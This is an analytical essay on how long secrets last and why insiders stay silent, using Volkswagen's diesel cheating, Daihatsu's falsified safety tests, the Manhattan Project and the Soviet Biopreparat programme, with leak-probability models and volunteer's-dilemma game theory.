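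A threat to sales finally worked. In July 2015 CARB refused to certify VW's 2016 diesels until it got better answers. On 27 July, prosecutors say, Schmidt and a colleague explained the cheating to Winterkorn and other executives "in unmistakable terms". Winterkorn denies that he understood the cause before September. Schmidt then flew to Michigan with an approved story, lied to two CARB officials and sent detailed updates to his boss and ten other senior people.

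Supervisors approved another script on 18 August for a meeting in California the next day. At that meeting, a VW engineer disobeyed them and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. According to ProPublica, he could no longer tolerate the deceit. His disclosure was the first known leak to a regulator, more than nine years after an engineer's warning email of May 2006 and 17 months after the road tests. A supervisor formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September, and the regulators announced it publicly on 18 September.

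The engineer told people who already had the measurements and had stopped believing VW's explanations. An engineer who approached them in 2007, before the first car was on sale, would have had to persuade them against the word of one of the world's largest carmakers. In the simple model, the road tests raised q, the chance that outsiders believe a leak, to nearly 1. They may also have raised p, because keeping the secret now meant lying to officials in person.

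Most of the other insiders tried to hide the evidence. In late August a VW lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several took this as a hint to delete them. About 40 VW and Audi employees deleted thousands of files, and at least two asked their counterparts at the contractor to do the same. Bosch engineers also deleted files. VW later recovered many of the documents.

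Audi's part of the secret lasted even longer, and the exposure of cheating in one engine did not prompt the people behind the other to come forward. On 2 November 2015, with a US criminal investigation already under way, VW publicly denied that its 3.0-litre engines had any forbidden software. Audi representatives admitted to one defeat device on 19 November and to more illegal elements the following July.

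### Why nobody talked

The insiders shared the guilt, because the engineers who wrote the software had broken the law, and so had every manager who approved it or ordered documents destroyed. Someone who learned of the software in 2012 could have reported it immediately with little fear of prosecution, but a year later would have had to explain the delay. Failing to act could also implicate someone. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*, prosecutors accuse the defendants in the newest trial of, among other things, knowing about the device and failing to stop the production and sale of the cars. VW admitted that the employees who deleted files wanted to protect themselves as well as the company.

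The software was also hard to recognise as a crime. US rules allow carmakers to reduce emissions controls in some conditions, for example to protect the engine from damage, if they disclose and justify each function that does so. A function is a defeat device if it reduces those controls in normal driving without a valid excuse. The engineer who wrote the warning in May 2006 called Audi's version the "acoustic function". If a colleague knew only that name and a few settings, the information would have meant little to a journalist. VW argued after the scandal that the software was legal outside North America, so some of its staff may honestly have been unsure. Those who heard the head of engine development tell people not to get caught did not have that excuse.

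Loyalty and fear also mattered. Liang had worked for VW for 34 years. Schmidt had joined straight from military service in 1997 and held his wedding in a VW dealership's showroom. The judge told Schmidt that he had committed his crime to impress senior management. Much of the evidence of his devotion comes from letters that his lawyer gave the court to seek a shorter sentence, so it should be treated with some caution. But VW employed about 110,000 people in its home state, and anyone who thought of exposing the company must have known that colleagues and neighbours would suffer. Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired VW's supervisory board for most of those years, boasted that he was ready to fire executives who did not deliver quickly.

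Approval from above probably did the most to keep people quiet. The engineers who objected in 2006 went to the head of their department, who ruled on the matter. After that, anyone who went to a regulator would have had to go against his decision, and those who stayed could reason that he was responsible. In 2013, engineers with doubts about the steering-wheel check also asked for a ruling and got one. This goes further than ordinary diffusion of responsibility because someone with authority had already made the decision.

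The case also exposes a weakness in how the simple model treats unhappy insiders. At the filter firm's leak rates, one employee with a moral objection could account for almost all the risk. Several VW employees had objections, and for nine years they raised them with their bosses. Complaining inside the company may have replaced leaking by making them feel they had done their part.

Some insiders may have continued to conceal what they knew after the secret came out. By November 2026, Braunschweig prosecutors had opened 34 proceedings over suspected false testimony, and one of the defendants in the fourth fraud trial is accused of lying as a witness in an earlier one.

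## Daihatsu: falsified safety tests over three decades

Staff at Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, falsified official vehicle tests as early as 1989. They apparently never asked their bosses for approval, which the engineers who cheated at Volkswagen had. Senior managers seem to have known nothing until someone told an outside organization in April 2023.

The main source is *調査報告書* (2023), the investigation report of an independent committee (ダイハツ工業第三者委員会) of two lawyers and a former transport ministry official. Daihatsu appointed the committee, which could not force anyone to talk and warned that an official investigation might reach different findings. Its conclusions about who knew of the falsification are therefore weaker than those about VW, where prosecutors could force people to talk.

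### 174 falsifications

A carmaker must show that a new model passes many tests before selling it. The committee found 174 cases in which staff had deliberately falsified a test, in addition to those Daihatsu had announced in April and May 2023. The 174 cases involved 25 kinds of test, 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023).

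| Method | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False entries in a test report | 143 | Staff ran a pedestrian-safety test faster than the rules allow, then wrote down a permitted speed |
| Tampering with cars or equipment | 28 | Staff set off airbags with a timer because the unit that should have triggered them was not ready |
| Altered data | 3 | In 1998 an engineer changed a chest measurement from above the 42 mm limit to 41.5 mm |

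The oldest known case dates from April 1989. To reach a target for engine power, engineers polished the air passages of a test engine and ground down its cylinder head, which they would not do to engines sold to customers. No test data survive to confirm this, so the committee relied on people's memories. One interviewee, who had kept past falsification to themselves for years, expressed relief at describing it for the first time.

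The 34 years between that test and the exposure of the fraud are a poor figure for comparison with other secrets, because the early cases may have been isolated. From 2014 onwards, the committee found a substantial number of cases every year. It blamed Daihatsu's drive to develop cars faster, which began in earnest after one model succeeded in 2011. Part of the increase arises because Daihatsu's own search of its files covered only models still in production or development. The nine years from 2014 are a safer figure for comparison with Volkswagen.

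Most of the falsifications probably did not hide a dangerous car. In its 2023 notice about Daihatsu's findings, *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について*, Japan's transport ministry (国土交通省) counted 142 that affected approval for the Japanese market. Daihatsu had checked them all and reported that 141 made no difference to whether the car met the standard or matched its specifications, but it was still investigating the other one.

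### Who took part and who knew

The people responsible worked in at least four departments, which handled crash safety, certification, emissions and engine development. Almost all ranked no higher than group leader, roughly a section supervisor, though the head of an office took part in a very few cases. The committee found no sign that more senior managers had ordered or tolerated the cheating, or that the chairman, president or vice president knew of it. CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal* quotes the committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami: "That upper management wasn't involved with workers is itself a problem."

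Managers had warnings about the conditions that led to the falsification. In a 2014 staff survey on quality, many employees wrote that schedules and costs came before quality, but the results seem to have gone no higher than department heads. At meetings in August 2020 and January 2021 attended by the three top executives, staff said that certification paperwork contained errors and that fixing the cause would require longer schedules. The executives agreed to add two weeks. Nobody suspected fraud at that point or looked for it.

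The committee describes the culprits by job, so the number of insiders can only be estimated. It was surely much smaller than the combined staff of the development division and the certification office, about 3,700 people, but larger than the number of culprits. For example, an engineer who wanted a timer to fire an airbag wrote the request on an order form for the crash test. Anyone who prepared the car from that form was a partial-knowledge insider, who could see the timer but might not know that Daihatsu would submit the result to a regulator.

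Suppose that 20 people knew of some falsification at any one time from 2014. Over nine years, that makes 180 person-years. At the invented leak rate of 1% per person per year, the simple model gives 1.8 expected leaks and an 83% chance of at least one, which is consistent with the one known leak. With 100 insiders, it gives nine expected leaks, so a single known leak would be surprising. Daihatsu therefore counts against the simple model only if the number of insiders was large, which is likely but unproven.

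Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, Daihatsu's staff also had no single secret to reveal. Many of the 174 falsifications may have been known only to the person who entered the false number and a colleague or two. An employee who reported a false tyre pressure in a speedometer test, for example, would not have exposed the other falsifications.

### The report that ended it

In April 2023 someone inside Daihatsu told an outside organization, which the committee does not name, that engineers were doctoring cars for side-impact tests. They had been cutting notches in the back of the plastic door lining so that it would break without leaving sharp edges. The organization raised this with Daihatsu, which confirmed it and made it public on 28 April. In its announcement Daihatsu referred to an "internal report", which sounds as if its own hotline had worked, but the committee clarified that the insider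 had reported to the outside organization.

The engineers heard about the report while preparing another car. They put a normal lining in the door for the examiner's inspection, then cut notches in it before the crash test the next day. On 9 May, with the scandal public and an internal investigation under way, an employee recorded a pass for a rear-door check that nobody had been able to do. The employee knew of the investigation but thought little of it, partly because it concerned a different test. As with Audi's larger diesels, other cheating continued after one part was exposed.

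Daihatsu found more falsification within weeks of starting to look. For a hybrid model, staff had crashed the left side of the car twice and submitted one of the results as the right side's. Anyone could have discovered this by comparing the laboratory's report with the one sent to the regulator, but the same department had run most crash tests and written both reports since at least 2013, and nobody else compared them. Daihatsu's auditors had reviewed certification in 2018 and concluded that the checks were too strict to leave room for falsified data. In December 2023, Daihatsu halted sales in Japan and abroad of every model it had developed that was still in production, as Fortune (2023) reported.

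### Why the staff kept quiet

Daihatsu's employees used the company's own hotline 1,968 times between January 2011 and June 2023, but the committee found no report that pointed to the falsified tests. In 2022 Daihatsu investigated about 40% of the reports it received, and in about 60% of those investigations it asked the department concerned to investigate itself. People who reported anonymously heard nothing back, even if they had left contact details. One employee wrote that a report led either to a cover-up or to a hunt for whoever had made it.

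The committee surveyed all the staff in development and certification in June and July 2023, and 98.5% replied. Asked to pick the causes of the misconduct from a list, 80% chose schedules that were too tight, 70% pressure to meet fixed launch dates, 57% a shortage of staff and 48% the company's culture. Only 28% chose habits handed down from the past, and 10% a disregard for safety. These answers call for some caution because the committee asked why people had cheated, not why others had said nothing. The scandal was also public by then, and it was more comfortable to blame the schedule than a colleague.

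The written comments are better evidence of why employees stayed silent. Several employees wrote that when someone told a manager a deadline was impossible, the manager asked why, how they would catch up and what they planned to do next. Answering took time they needed for the work, and they got no extra people to help. Managers had little idea what testing involved, partly because Daihatsu had merged 15 development departments into two in 2011 and given each manager far more to oversee. In meetings, managers sometimes publicly reprimanded whoever had caused a delay.

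So speaking up had a definite downside and seemed to do little good. Those who altered the speed in the pedestrian tests reasoned that a car that passed at a higher speed must be safe, because a faster impact is harder to pass. The rules might even have allowed the result, but the engineer would have had to explain it to the examiners. Others did not know the rules well enough to be sure they were breaking them. A colleague who noticed such a false entry would have had to risk a career to report what looked like bad paperwork.

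The committee also opened its own hotline for three weeks that summer for the staff of Daihatsu and 46 Japanese subsidiaries, and received five reports. The survey, which questioned each person individually, got 3,642 replies and helped uncover falsifications that the committee had not known about. People who had already answered the survey had less reason to call, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the difference fits a familiar pattern in which people answer direct questions but do not volunteer what they assume someone else has already said.

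### The volunteer's dilemma

Game theorists model this diffusion of responsibility as a volunteer's dilemma. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the model to people who pass someone injured as they leave a room, when one of them has to stop and help. The model also applies to fraud.

Suppose that n witnesses each decide, without consulting the others, whether to speak, and that one witness speaking is enough to expose the secret. Exposure is worth b to every witness, whoever speaks. A witness who speaks loses c, which is less than b. A single witness will speak, because b − c is positive. If there are two or more, each would rather someone else spoke.

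In the symmetric equilibrium everyone behaves in the same way and nobody can do better by behaving differently. Let s be the chance that any one witness stays silent. A witness who speaks gets b − c for certain. A witness who stays silent gets b unless all the other n − 1 are silent too, which is worth b × (1 − s^(n−1)) on average. People leave such a choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to them, so

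b − c = b × (1 − s^(n−1)), and therefore s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that all n stay silent is s multiplied by itself n times:

chance that nobody speaks = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If a witness's loss from speaking is half the benefit of exposure, c/b is 0.5. The last column below shows what would happen if witnesses in a large group spoke as readily as witnesses in a pair.

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness speaks | Chance that nobody speaks | Chance that nobody speaks, if each spoke half the time |
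|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 49% | practically zero |

Adding witnesses makes silence more likely, the opposite of what the simple model predicts. Each person's chance of speaking falls about as fast as the number of witnesses grows, so the expected number of speakers hardly changes between 10 witnesses and 50.

The chance that all witnesses stay silent rises mostly with the first few witnesses and never exceeds c/b, however large the group. Beyond about ten witnesses, how much a witness loses by speaking matters far more than the number of witnesses. Ten witnesses all stay silent 8% of the time if c/b is 0.1 and 89% of the time if it is 0.9.

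This also limits how much the dilemma can explain at Daihatsu. The formula describes a single decision, but the staff faced a new one with every falsified test. If 50 witnesses made the choice independently each year with c/b at 0.5, the chance that all of them would stay silent for nine years is only 0.2%. For an even chance of nine silent years, c/b would have to be about 0.93. In practice the yearly choices are not independent, because someone who kept quiet last time has a reason to do so again. But the calculation suggests that diffusion of responsibility was not enough by itself, and that the staff must also have thought exposure barely worth the trouble. Their comments to the committee also support this.

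### What happens in the laboratory

Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, tested the idea with a bargaining game. One player, the proposer, divides a pot of money among the others. Insiders know the size of the pot, and outsiders do not. Outsiders can reject an offer that seems unfair, and insiders can reveal the size of the pot at a small cost.

An insider's motive for revealing the size of the pot depends on how large it is. If the pot is small, a low offer may be fair, and an insider who says so can protect their own money by keeping the outsiders from rejecting it. If the pot is large, the proposer may be cheating the outsiders, and an insider gains nothing by telling them.

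When only one insider could reveal the pot, close to 60% did so, whether it was large or small. When a second insider could also reveal it, the share fell to 20% for large pots but did not fall for small ones. Insiders left the responsibility to the other only when they had nothing to gain themselves.

The drop from 60% to 20% is big enough that adding a second insider makes exposure less likely. If two insiders each speak 20% of the time, independently, there is a 36% chance that at least one does, compared with 60% for an insider alone. But the experiment compared only one insider with two, and the sums of money were small, so it is weak evidence about a department of forty.

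Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, had people play the game in groups of various sizes. As the theory predicts, each person volunteered less often in a larger group. The theory also predicts that the chance of nobody volunteering, which matters most for secrets, rises with group size, but it did not. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes this as the typical result in experiments.

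A small departure from the theory can produce this result. With 50 witnesses and c/b at 0.5, the theory predicts that each speaks 1.4% of the time, which leaves a 49% chance that all of them stay silent. If each speaks 5% of the time instead, perhaps out of decency or because they have misjudged the others, that chance drops to 8%. The safest reading of the experiments is that each extra witness usually adds some risk, but less than the simple model assumes.

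Corporate fraud may resemble the large pots more than the standard dilemma, in which every player gains when somebody volunteers. A Daihatsu engineer who exposed a falsified crash test would mostly have protected strangers. This is a reason to give Choo and colleagues' result more weight than a game with two insiders would otherwise deserve, though nobody seems to have run their game with ten insiders.

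### When more witnesses do mean more risk

Witnesses differ, although the dilemma treats them as identical. Someone who is about to retire or has another job lined up has less to lose, and if everyone knows who that is, the obvious outcome is for that person to speak while the rest wait. A larger group is more likely to include such a person. Members of a group can also reduce the risk of speaking by sharing it, since a company can dismiss one complainer more easily than ten who have signed the same letter.

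Rewards change insiders' incentives more thoroughly. If the first person to speak earns a payment, or escapes punishment as the first cartel member to confess often does, waiting is risky because someone else may speak first. Each extra witness adds to the pressure. The laboratory results with small pots fit this, because self-interest removed the diffusion of responsibility even though insiders could have saved the cost by leaving the reporting to each other. Bigus and Momsen conclude in *Whistleblowing*, a survey of the law and economics of the subject, that rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but can have unwanted side effects.

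A person with a strong conscience, who would speak whatever the others did, ends the silence at once. But if employees know only that such a person might be among them, the rest become less likely to speak. Suppose that one employee in a hundred is like this, that everybody knows the proportion, and that c/b is 0.5 for the rest. In a group of 50, each of the others then has a 0.4% chance of speaking instead of 1.4%, because somebody else may well speak for them. This exactly offsets the chance that the group includes someone who always speaks, so the chance of total silence is still 49%.

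At about 70 witnesses, the ordinary employees have stopped speaking altogether. Each further witness only adds another chance of including someone with a conscience, so the chance of silence falls to 37% for 100 witnesses and 13% for 200. Nobody at Daihatsu made such calculations, and a different proportion of people with a conscience would move the turning point. The turning point also comes much sooner if witnesses do not expect a colleague to speak out of conscience, because they then have less reason to stay silent themselves. In that case, the chance of silence rises from 25% for two witnesses to 42% for ten, then falls to 30% for 50.

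## Two secret weapons programmes: the Manhattan Project and Biopreparat

Nobody at Volkswagen or Daihatsu seems to have planned how many colleagues would know about the cheating. A government that builds a weapon in secret has to plan this, because it may need tens of thousands of workers and cannot trust them all. The United States relied on compartmentalization to keep the atomic bomb secret, and the Soviet Union did the same with germ weapons, so that nearly everyone involved was at most a partial-knowledge insider.

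The American public knew nothing of the bomb until the government announced it in August 1945, though spies had already given the design to the Soviet Union. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons programme, ran for about 16 years before a senior insider defected. Compartmentalization helped keep both secrets, but less than one might expect from the size of the two workforces.

### Half a million workers

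The Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to build the atomic bomb, employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, notes that this familiar figure excludes everyone who had already left. In an average month, a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, quit or lost their jobs. He estimates from a declassified personnel report that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, roughly one American in 250.

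The 485,000 may count some people more than once because they were rehired. But workers who quit still knew what they had seen, so the larger figure is the better count of people who could have talked.

Most Manhattan Project workers knew little that they could have revealed. Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?* reports that Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, had 75,000 residents by the end of the war and did not appear on maps. Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* quotes Bill Wilcox, who worked there, as saying that he asked at his job interview what he would be doing and learned only that it was secret. It adds that only officials and top scientists knew what the project was for. Not knowing does not seem to have driven people away, since the recorded reasons for resigning from construction at Hanford include illness, other jobs, the draft and bad living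 conditions, but not secrecy.

Nobody counted the people who knew the Manhattan Project's purpose. *Life* magazine guessed in August 1945 that a few dozen men had understood the project fully and that perhaps a thousand others knew it had to do with atoms. A few dozen is too low, because hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, knew exactly what they were making. One or two thousand seems a fair guess, or less than half a percent of everyone who worked on the project. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

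### Groves's rule and the exception at Los Alamos

Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", a phrase that Wellerstein uses as a chapter title in *Knowledge and the bomb*. His rule, Groves wrote in a memoir, was that each man should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". Scientists at one site needed permission to discuss their work with scientists at another. Documents used code names such as "tuballoy" for uranium.

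Groves believed that the rule also made people work better, because it kept them to their own task. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) describes how Groves saw the scientists' contribution as crucial but only one of many components. From that point of view, a physicist who worried about somebody else's component was wasting time.

The scientists disagreed, and at Los Alamos they mostly got their way. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, and his colleagues argued that building a bomb was a single problem. Chemists, for example, could not decide which impurities to remove from plutonium without knowing how they would affect an explosion. Oppenheimer therefore let scientists talk across divisions and held a weekly colloquium where they heard about one another's progress. Groves disliked this but accepted it, and instead isolated the whole laboratory with fences, censored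 mail and limits on travel. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, found even these restrictions excessive and resigned after about six weeks.

The exception helped in 1944, when measurements showed that plutonium from the Hanford reactors would give off too many stray neutrons for the bomb design the laboratory had chosen, in which a gun fired one piece of metal into another. Within weeks Oppenheimer had reorganized the staff around a different design, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. He probably could not have done that so quickly if the physicists had not known what their measurements were for.

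### Loose talk and four spies

The Manhattan Project leaked often. The Army's internal history records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 onwards. If the project employed an average of about 100,000 people until the war ended two years later, there was about one case per 130 person-years, a leak rate of about 0.75% a year. The true rate could be higher, because the Army cannot have heard about every leak, or somewhat lower if some of the cases date from after the war. Either way, it is more than a thousand times the rate that Grimes calculated for PRISM.

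This talk exposed almost nothing. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran a story by a columnist who had holidayed in New Mexico. He described a forbidden city run by a "second Einstein" and passed on local guesses about what went on there, including a ray that could stop aircraft engines. The article was a serious breach because it named Oppenheimer, but readers could not have learned from it that the city was building an atomic bomb. In June 1943 the government had asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy, and most complied.

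Silence can also reveal a secret, even without an insider's help. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

The leaks that mattered came from Los Alamos, where historians know of four people who passed information to the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer. Fuchs and Hall both volunteered to spy. If 1,000 people at Los Alamos knew the project's purpose for two years each, four spies imply a leak rate of 0.2% per person per year. The headcount is a guess, and there may be other spies whom nobody has found, since historians identified Seborer only in 2019.

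The Army had not told Greenglass what he was working on. He later testified that he learned it was an atomic bomb from his wife, who had heard it from his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, a Soviet agent. Outsiders had combined enough fragments of information to explain an insider's work to him.

Stricter limits on access to information might not have stopped the worst of the spies. Fuchs and Hall both worked on using explosives to compress plutonium, so they needed to know much of what they gave away. When Truman hinted to Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about it.

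Americans learned of the project on 6 August 1945, when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they were astounded to hear of a secret operation comparable in size to the country's car industry. The project had stayed secret from the public even though the Soviet government, which had looked for it, had already discovered it.

### Biopreparat's three explanations

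In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The following year it founded Biopreparat to develop them under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical agency. Kanatjan Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, became its second-in-command. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), puts the whole programme at more than 60,000 people in the late 1980s, of whom about 30,000 worked for Biopreparat. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* gives a total of 65,000. The memoir is a rich source, but other researchers doubt parts of it, such as the claim that the military planned to put anthrax on its largest missiles.

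Biopreparat told its employees different things about their work depending on their clearance. An "open legend" described an institute's research as civilian, which was true of about 15% of it. People with more access were told a "closed legend", that the institute was developing defences against germ weapons. Only those with a special clearance, called F, officially knew that it was developing weapons for attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet government classified the germ programme even more highly than its nuclear weapons, because only the germ programme was illegal under international law.

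Biopreparat's institutes had post office box numbers instead of addresses. At Omutninsk, a plant in a forest in western Russia, the gate guards wore no uniforms. The industrial workers there made real pesticides and did not know that the young graduates scrubbing floors beside them were training to mass-produce germs. Alibek was an army colonel but carried a second identity card that listed him as a civilian.

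The clearances are a poor guide to what people knew. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only someone very naive could have failed to see what the work was for. Alibek and Handelman write that staff always knew more than their leaders imagined, because of gossip, rivalry and curiosity. Former employees told Zilinskas in interviews that they had picked up military secrets from army colleagues while working or relaxing with them.

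The KGB, the Soviet security service, gave a justification to those who did know. When Alibek arrived at Omutninsk in 1975, an officer told him in a five-minute interview that the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning germ weapons and that the Americans were lying about obeying it. Alibek believed him. Other scientists later told Zilinskas and his co-author that they had found such briefings crude. But a scientist who accepted the story could see the work as defending the country, and nobody in authority raised the ethics of it with Alibek again.

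The Soviet Foreign Ministry had to deny the programme without officially knowing that it existed. By 1989 a commission on American complaints was meeting almost monthly, with Biopreparat's representatives posing as experts on defence against germs. At one meeting Alibek insisted that Omutninsk made pesticides. Nikita Smidovich, a department chief at the ministry, replied that he was not stupid and that they could at least tell him the truth, but they did not. In Pozen's terms, a deep secret had become a shallow one, because Smidovich now knew that his colleagues were hiding something.

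### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

Around the start of April 1979, a technician at Compound 19, a military plant in Sverdlovsk, took a clogged filter off an exhaust pipe and left a note. According to Alibek and Handelman, the supervisor forgot to enter this in the logbook, and the next shift started the machines that dried anthrax. Spores blew over the neighbourhood for several hours. At least 68 people died in the following weeks.

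The authorities said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. They jailed several black-market traders for selling it and had stray dogs killed. KGB officers posing as doctors took false death certificates to the families.

The secret leaked within about six months. In October 1979 a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that had killed many people. American analysts then reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Each piece of evidence was weak alone, but US intelligence concluded from them together that the plant had released anthrax.

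Persuading anyone else took far longer. The Central Intelligence Agency asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence, and he was sceptical. Most of it was second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Vets had also reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people, which fitted the Soviet explanation that blamed meat. Soviet scientists presented that explanation at meetings in the United States in 1988, and Meselson told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported it.

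The explanation was discredited only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it. Meselson led research teams to the city in 1992 and 1993. They saw clear signs of inhaled anthrax in tissue from the victims' chests and found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. Meselson published the findings in 1994 and accepted that the plant was to blame.

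News of the accident leaked within six months. Intelligence analysts were convinced in about a year, but one of their best-informed critics was convinced only after 15. The Soviet government held the hospital records and kept foreigners out of the city, so Meselson had nothing he could check. Compartmentalization had little to do with the delay. In the simple model, the government kept q, the chance that outsiders believe a leak, low for years after it had lost control of the leaks.

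Secrecy also kept the programme from learning from the accident. Nobody punished the supervisor, because a proper inquiry would have raised questions inside the government. The army transferred him to an anthrax plant in Kazakhstan that Alibek ran, without telling Alibek what the supervisor had done. Alibek also blames the cover-up for extra deaths, saying that city workers stirred up the spores when they hosed down streets and roofs. Meselson's findings make this doubtful, because inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, so a single release could explain the late cases.

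### Pasechnik, Alibek and two quiet governments

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris. (Zilinskas gives the month as March, but Alibek ties the defection to a conference in late October.) Alibek had approved the trip so that Pasechnik could look at a French company's equipment. Pasechnik was the first Biopreparat scientist or technician to defect.

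Biopreparat's managers decided to destroy everything related to weapons at Pasechnik's institute and to make it truly civilian. The programme continued without the institute. Pasechnik had led one part of the programme, and compartmentalization limited what he could describe of the rest.

Britain and the United States believed Pasechnik and told almost nobody. They kept their May 1990 complaint to Moscow private because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was cutting other weapons and facing trouble at home. Gorbachev denied that there was a programme. British and American experts visited Soviet sites in 1991, and their hosts lied about what they were seeing. The press did not identify Pasechnik until 1994, as Zilinskas notes in an earlier article. By then Alibek, who moved to the United States in 1992, had given officials there their first comprehensive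 account of the programme.

Yeltsin banned the programme in April 1992, and in September Russia formally admitted that it had broken the convention. The visits that followed never reached the main military laboratories and stopped after 1994. Russian law now makes it a crime to reveal anything about the old programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Someone able to act on the secret had learned it in 1989, but exposure did not end the weapons work, and the Soviet Union's collapse probably did more to end it.

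### A formula for divided knowledge

For an organization that divides its knowledge, it helps to separate the K full-knowledge insiders from the U partial-knowledge insiders and give each group its own rate, p(K) and p(U):

yearly leak risk ≈ K × p(K) + U × p(U)

The result is the yearly leak risk, meaning the expected number of leaks per year. The chance of at least one leak within t years is then 1 − exp(−t × yearly leak risk).

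In a hypothetical organization of 1,000 people, 20 know everything and 980 know fragments. The assumed leak rates are 0.5% a year for each person with full knowledge and 0.01% for each person with partial knowledge. The 20 then contribute 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 expected leaks a year and the 980 contribute 980 × 0.0001 = 0.098, for a total of about 0.2. If all 1,000 knew everything, the total would be 1,000 × 0.005 = 5.

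| Who knows what | Expected leaks a year | Chance of a leak in one year | Median time to the first leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 know all, 980 know fragments | 0.2 | 18% | 3.5 years |
| All 1,000 know everything | 5 | over 99% | 7 weeks |

At these rates, telling one more person everything adds about as much risk as hiring 50 people who know only fragments. A headcount of 1,000 is therefore almost useless without a rough idea of K.

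The rates are invented, and the answer is sensitive to p(U). If fragments leak at 0.1% a year instead of 0.01%, the total rises from 0.2 to 1.08, and nine-tenths of the risk comes from people who do not know what they are working on. The two weapons programmes give some idea of real values, though every headcount in this table is a guess:

| Group | People | Years | Known leaks | Leak rate per year |
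|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos staff who knew the purpose | 1,000 | 2 | 4 spies | 0.2% |
| The whole Manhattan Project | 100,000 | 2 | 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaks | 0.75% |
| Biopreparat staff with F clearance | 200 | 16 | 1 defection | 0.03% |

The figure of 200 for Biopreparat assumes F clearance was as rare across its 30,000 staff as it was at Vector. If Domaradskij was right and nearly everyone understood, the rate falls to about two in a million, close to Grimes's figure for PRISM. The Soviet rate is also low because few of these people could travel abroad or talk to a foreign journalist. Pasechnik left at almost the first opportunity Alibek records.

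People on the Manhattan Project who mostly knew fragments seem to have leaked more often than the scientists who knew the purpose. This does not necessarily contradict the example's assumption, because the two rows measure different things. A machinist complaining in a bar about a strange pipe could count as loose talk, while the spies handed over designs. The example's 0.01% makes sense only as the rate of leaks that could do real damage. One can instead use the rate for all leaks and multiply each group's term by its own q.

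### When fragments meet

The formula adds up leaks as if each stood alone, but American analysts got further with Sverdlovsk by laying fragments side by side. Suppose that a secret has m pieces, that n people know each piece, that each of them leaks at rate p, and that an outsider needs all m pieces. The chance that a given piece has leaked within t years is 1 − exp(−npt), so the chance that all of them have is

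(1 − exp(−npt))^m

If the 980 partial-knowledge insiders are split into four groups of 245, each with a different piece of the secret, and the leak rate stays at 0.01%, there is a 62% chance that at least one piece has leaked after ten years. The chance that two or more have leaked is 21%, and the chance that all four have is 0.2%. An outsider who can work out the secret from any two pieces is therefore about a hundred times as likely to succeed as one who needs all four.

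If people talk as freely as they did on the Manhattan Project, at a rate of 0.75% a year, the chance that all four pieces have leaked reaches 50% within a year. The pieces would still be scattered among bartenders, relatives and local newspapers, and someone would have to collect them and recognize that they belonged together. Intelligence agencies do this kind of work, so the Manhattan Project's secret was probably safer from accidental discovery than from a deliberate search.

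This calculation also assumes that leaks are independent. But an émigré newspaper's report led analysts to re-examine pictures they already had, so one leak raised the value of the others.

### Trust against exposure

Groves restricted knowledge at the expense of the work. Criminals who do the same also lose trust in one another. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) models this trade-off between secrecy and trust mathematically. Members of a criminal organization cannot sue one another for breaking a promise. If one member holds damaging information about another, however, the threat of using it deters cheating, so the two can rely on each other. But the police can get the same information from anyone they catch.

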